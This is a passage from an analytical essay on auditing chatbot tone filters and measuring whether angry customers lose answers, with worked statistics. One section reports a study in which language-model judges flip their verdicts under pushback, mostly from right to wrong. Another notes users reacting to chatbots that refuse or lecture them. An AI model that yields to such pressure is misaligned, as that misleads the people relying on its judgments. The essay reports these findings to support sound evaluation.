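Experiments on politeness are closer to the paired test because they hold the question fixed and change the tone, but their results differ on whether rudeness lowers or raises performance. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) summarises two of them. In 2024, Yin and colleagues tested prompts in English, Chinese and Japanese and found that impolite wording often lowered performance, while extra courtesy did not reliably improve it. In 2025, Dobariya and Kumar gave ChatGPT-4o 50 multiple-choice questions, and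 its accuracy averaged 84.8% with the rudest prompts and 80.8% with the most polite, which would be a tone penalty of about minus four points.

A four-point difference on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. Suppose that in one run the model answered two questions correctly only with the rude prompt, and no questions correctly only with the polite one. This difference would not be significant under McNemar's test, which treats each of the two questions as a coin toss, because two tosses come up the same way half the time. Dobariya and Kumar averaged ten runs, which makes the result steadier for those 50 questions, but a different 50 could easily give a different result.

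Yin and colleagues also used other tasks and languages, and their paper appeared before ChatGPT-4o, so both results could be correct. Neither is much help in predicting how a whole support system treats angry customers, because a model could answer just as many exam questions correctly when users are rude while a classifier in front of it still blocks a quarter of those customers.

### Using a model to score the answers

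Scoring 200 grievances at four tones means reading 800 replies, and repeated runs multiply the work, so many companies will want a language model to do it. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, tested how stable a language model's verdicts are. Nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google judged material on 14 tasks, including whether text was toxic, whether an exchange was unsafe and whether a reply had refused a request. The researchers recorded each model's first verdict and then tried to change it.

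The judges changed 2–9% of their verdicts when the researchers gave them no new information and only repeated the question, added a random string of characters to the instructions or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. They changed 25–71%, depending on the model, when the researchers pushed back with scripted objections over ten turns, and 62–91% when another model argued with them and adapted its case as it went.

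These rates are probably higher than a company would see on ordinary complaints, because the researchers chose items that judges were likely to be uncertain about. The 2–9% figure matters most, because nobody argues with the judge in a paired test. If a judge wrongly reversed 5% of its verdicts at random, the invented penalty of 12 points would appear as about 10.8, and the number of grievances with a changed result would rise from 36 to about 48. The company would underestimate the penalty and be less certain that it existed. A judge that made more mistakes about replies to angry customers would be worse, because its errors could create a penalty or hide one.

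Among the scripted objections used to pressure the model, one claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the verdict had more effect than one expression of mild doubt, one counterargument or one appeal to an expert. A prompt that mentions the filter's decision, or another reviewer's opinion, might influence a model judge in a similar way. Model judges, like human ones, should therefore not be told what the filter decided.

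Judgments about refusal were especially easy to change. When the researchers expressed mild doubt, the judges changed 26.9% of their yes-or-no verdicts on whether a reply to a political prompt had refused. When told that other reviewers disagreed, they changed 69.2%. The figures for toxicity were 18.8% and 25.1%. Deciding whether a customer got a useful answer is more like judging refusal than judging toxicity, so a company can't assume that a model that judges toxicity consistently will also score replies consistently.

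Where the researchers had correct labels to compare with, challenging a verdict changed it from right to wrong far more often than from wrong to right. A manager who dislikes a score and asks the model whether it is sure may therefore get a less accurate one.

A model that gives consistent verdicts when unchallenged may still change them easily under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus changed 2% of its verdicts when nobody challenged them, the lowest rate of the nine models, but 44% under sustained pressure, the fourth-highest rate. None of these models is among the newest, and their successors may be steadier.

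*Jagged Judges* found that disagreement among the judges was the best signal of an unstable verdict available from asking each model once. A company could have three or more models score every reply and send any replies they disagree about to a person. Models can also agree and be wrong, so people should check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts, including some for each tone. The company should choose one scale before it starts, because the judges tended to change their verdicts in opposite directions on yes-or-no questions and on five-point scales.

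### Auditing the blocked conversations

Suppose a company's filter blocked 2,000 conversations last month. The company draws 200 of them at random and mixes them with conversations that the filter let through, including some with hostile wording. Reviewers see each conversation up to the point where the filter acted or would have acted. They don't see the filter's score or the block notice, because if they knew which conversations the filter had blocked, they might look for a reason to agree with it.

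For each conversation, reviewers decide separately whether it contains a complaint and whether it contains abuse under the company's written rule. Two people should review each conversation, with a third to settle disagreements, and the company should report how often they disagreed. In this example, the 200 blocked conversations turn out like this:

| | Complaint | No complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
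| Abuse | 12 | 120 | 132 |
| Not abuse | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The company made 68 false blocks in the sample. Sixty of the 200 conversations contained complaints, including 12 that were also abusive but still needed an answer.

If 60 of 200 sampled blocks are complaints, about 30% of all 2,000 are, or 600. The suppression rate is suppressed complaints as a share of all complaints, including those that got through. If the company answered another 12,000 complaints that month, and nobody has yet answered the 600, the rate is

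600 ÷ (600 + 12,000) = 4.8%

The 600 belongs in both the numerator and the denominator, because the people who wrote those messages complained too. Dividing by the 12,000 alone would give 5%. The error is small here but grows quickly as a filter gets stricter. Complaints the company left unanswered for other reasons also belong in the denominator.

With a sample of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 470 to 730 suppressed complaints, or a rate between 3.8% and 5.7%. If the 12,000 is also an estimate, based on a sample of the conversations that got through, the range would be a little wider.

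The company should count grievances, not messages. If the filter blocks the double-charged customer four times, an audit that counts each message would record four complaints instead of one. Staff can prevent this by grouping messages by customer and order before they draw the sample.

A company can audit its filter only if it keeps the messages the filter blocks. It has to store them for at least a few weeks, limit who can read them and then delete them. The reviewers will read some of the worst messages the company receives, so they need short sessions and the right to skip a message.

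### Complaints lost outside the block log

Some blocked customers phone or email instead and get an answer, so the filter delays their complaints but doesn't suppress them. To find these cases, staff can look for another contact about the same order within, say, 30 days. If a quarter of the 60 customers in the sample got an answer elsewhere, the estimate of suppressed complaints falls from 600 to 450.

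Other complaints go unanswered even though the filter doesn't block them. For example, the chatbot asks a customer to be respectful but doesn't address her refund, and she leaves. To find these complaints, the company can search for chats that ended soon after a remark about tone and have reviewers read a sample. If 1,500 chats ended this way and 20 out of a sample of 100 contained an unanswered complaint, the company would add about 300 to its count of suppressed complaints.

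| What the audit counts | Suppressed complaints | Suppression rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints among the blocked conversations | 600 | 4.8% |
| The same, minus those answered later by another route | 450 | 3.6% |
| The same, plus complaints abandoned after a remark about tone | 750 | 5.9% |

The table assumes that the 12,000 answered complaints include those answered by phone or email. The last row is the least certain, because people abandon chats for many reasons, such as finding the answer themselves or being called away. Researchers can roughly estimate how many would have left anyway by comparing these chats with ones in which the customer had a similar problem but the chatbot did not mention tone.

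Some customers whose complaints were blocked would not have received a useful answer even without the filter. The company can find out how many with a randomised trial, if its filter can record what it detects without acting, as AWS's can. For a month, the company lets a random half of the flagged conversations through to the chatbot and blocks the rest as usual. Possible threats go to a person in both halves. If the 2,000 flagged conversations split evenly, each half should contain about 300 complaints. Suppose 240 of the complaints let through receive a useful answer, compared with 75 of those blocked. The filter prevents 165 useful answers for every 1,000 conversations it blocks, or 330 for all 2,000. The table's figure of 450 is higher because it includes 120 customers the chatbot would have failed anyway.

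A trial like this gives better evidence than reading logs, and the risk is low if only software processes the messages. The trial would be harder to justify if flagged messages go straight to employees.

### Results by dialect and language

Some customers may face a much larger penalty than the average, since classifiers often score African American English as more hostile than other English. In the paired test, speakers of the dialect should write their own calm and angry versions of each grievance, because asking a model to imitate the dialect would test the system on a stereotype.

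Suppose messages in mainstream English get useful answers 94% of the time when calm and 82% when angry, and messages in African American English 90% and 70%. The tone penalty, the drop from calm to angry, is 12 points for mainstream English and 20 for African American English. Reporting only these penalties would leave out the four-point gap between the calm rates, which means that customers who write in African American English get fewer useful answers even when they are calm.

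Detecting a difference between two groups' penalties takes more data than measuring the penalty for one group. If the company tested 200 separate grievances in each dialect, the eight-point difference between the penalties would have a margin of error of about eight points either way, so the true difference might be zero. A company that tests 50 messages per group and finds no significant difference has learned very little about whether one exists.

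Complaints in other languages also need native writers. Swear words differ in strength between languages, and a translated insult may sound comic or far too harsh. The calm versions should sound ordinary to a native speaker, because a literal translation of polite English can sound cold in one language and grovelling in another.

In the log audit, language is usually easy to record, but dialect is harder because a company rarely knows how its customers speak at home. Software that guesses dialect from spelling will make mistakes and may worry customers. Reviewers who speak the dialect can mark the conversations in which they recognise it. A random sample of 200 blocks may contain only a handful from a smaller group, so the company should sample extra blocks from that group and adjust for this when calculating the overall rate. If 40 of 400 complaints in Spanish never got an answer because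 of their tone, the suppression rate for Spanish is 10%, which an overall rate of 4.8% would hide.

### Counting the abuse that gets through

A company can reduce its suppression rate to zero by switching the filter off, so anyone who reports the rate should also report how much abuse the filter missed.

The blocked sample contained 132 abusive conversations out of 200, so the filter caught about 1,320 that month. To estimate how many it missed, reviewers have to read a sample of the conversations it let through. Abuse is rare among these, so the estimate is imprecise. Suppose the filter let through 50,000 conversations and reviewers found three abusive ones in a random sample of 1,000. That suggests the filter missed about 150 and caught about 90% of all abusive conversations. But with only three found, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 440, and the catch rate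 anywhere from 75% to 98%.

Reading more of the conversations that score just below the threshold is more efficient, since abuse is more common there, but the reviewers then have to weight the results. If they read one in ten of the conversations just below the threshold and one in 100 of the others, each abusive conversation they find in the first group represents ten, and each in the second represents 100. They can't skip the low scores, because the message the company most needs to find, the polite one about Dana walking alone to the car park, would probably have one of the lowest scores in the log.

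A single total is also misleading because some abuse and some complaints are more serious than others. The company should list missed threats separately from missed insults, and suppressed safety reports separately from complaints about a late parcel. A new threshold that lets the company answer 300 more complaints but lets through 40 more insults to a chatbot is probably an improvement. If it instead lets through 40 more slurs against employees, the company should find another way to answer those complaints.

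Both measurements need to be repeated whenever the classifier, model or threshold changes. Some of the test grievances should stay hidden from developers, because a team that can see all 200 may fix the replies to those grievances without fixing the general problem.

### A large study that can't isolate tone

In November 2026, news outlets reported what seemed to be direct evidence about the downsides of being rude to chatbots, from Searchable, a company founded in 2025 that helps businesses get found in AI searches. According to a Ukrainian report, 24 Канал's *Чому не варто лаяти чат-боти та як агресія погіршує відповіді ШІ* (2026), the company analysed 8 million messages that users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude had shared voluntarily between September 2025 and September 2026. NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes the headline results that 33% of American users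 had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory.

Press accounts disagree about how often chatbots solved users' problems. *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (葉, 2026) reports that they solved 24% when users insulted them and 35% when users didn't. But 24 Канал quotes two of the company's staff, who put the solved share at 31% for complaints with swearing and 41% for calm, clear corrections. They say 35% of problems stayed unfixed with swearing and 24% with calm corrections. It looks as if 葉 or an earlier report mistook these unfixed shares for the solved ones, so 31% and 41% are more likely to be right. The gap in solved problems is 11 points in 葉's account and 10 in the staff's.

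Even in the staff's figures, about a third of the complaints in each group were counted as neither solved nor unsolved. Perhaps the chatbot partly fixed the problem, or the user left without saying whether it was fixed. The news reports don't explain how the company decided that a problem was solved, but it presumably used software, since there were 8 million messages. If the software treated thanks as a sign of success, it would have undercounted successes among people who were still annoyed.

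A larger problem is that a hard request could cause both the swearing and the chatbot's failure. According to 葉, 52% of the hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. People who have had several bad answers are more likely to swear, and also more likely to have a problem the chatbot can't solve.

This could account for the whole gap. Suppose chatbots solve 51% of easy problems and 21% of hard ones, whatever the user's tone, and that people with hard problems swear more:

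| | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm complaints | 102 of 200 (51%) | 21 of 100 (21%) | 123 of 300 (41%) |
| Complaints with swearing | 51 of 100 (51%) | 42 of 200 (21%) | 93 of 300 (31%) |

The last column matches the staff's figures exactly, even though swearing has no effect in this example. The 41% and 31% could therefore arise whether or not rudeness made any difference, and the table doesn't show which was true of the real chats.

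The two groups may also have differed in what they told the chatbot. "Calm, clear corrections" are clear as well as calm. "It's the wrong folder" may succeed where "you useless idiot" fails because only the first identifies the mistake. NEWStalk 870 passes on similar advice to tell the chatbot exactly what went wrong and skip any preamble, polite or rude. A fair comparison would use messages that identify the same mistake and differ only in tone, such as "It's the wrong folder" and "It's the wrong fucking folder".

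Timing could also matter. Someone who swears in the tenth message may give up on the eleventh, while someone who makes a calm correction in the second has time for several more attempts. The angry user's problem would then go unsolved because nine bad answers had led her to leave.

24 Канал nevertheless describes the research as having proved that rudeness directly harms the answers, and NEWStalk 870 says a chatbot performs worse if users are abusive. The data can't support either claim, but they can't rule out an effect either, and in some of the exam-style tests models were slightly less accurate when prompts were rude. The messages came from people who chose to share them, and were sent to general-purpose assistants rather than billing desks, so any effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere.

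葉 reports that 8% of the hostile messages came after a chatbot had refused a request on safety grounds or lectured the user. The coverage mostly overlooked this finding, but it is the most useful one for a company that runs a tone filter. Some of the hostility that filters detect may be a reaction to safety measures, though the figure doesn't separate justified refusals from mistaken ones.

Anyone with access to the chats could test the effect of tone properly. They could take 200 conversations at the point where the user first swore, remove only the swearing from that message, and send both versions to the same model with the same history. Since the problem and the earlier failed answers would be the same in both versions, they could calculate a tone penalty by comparing the replies.
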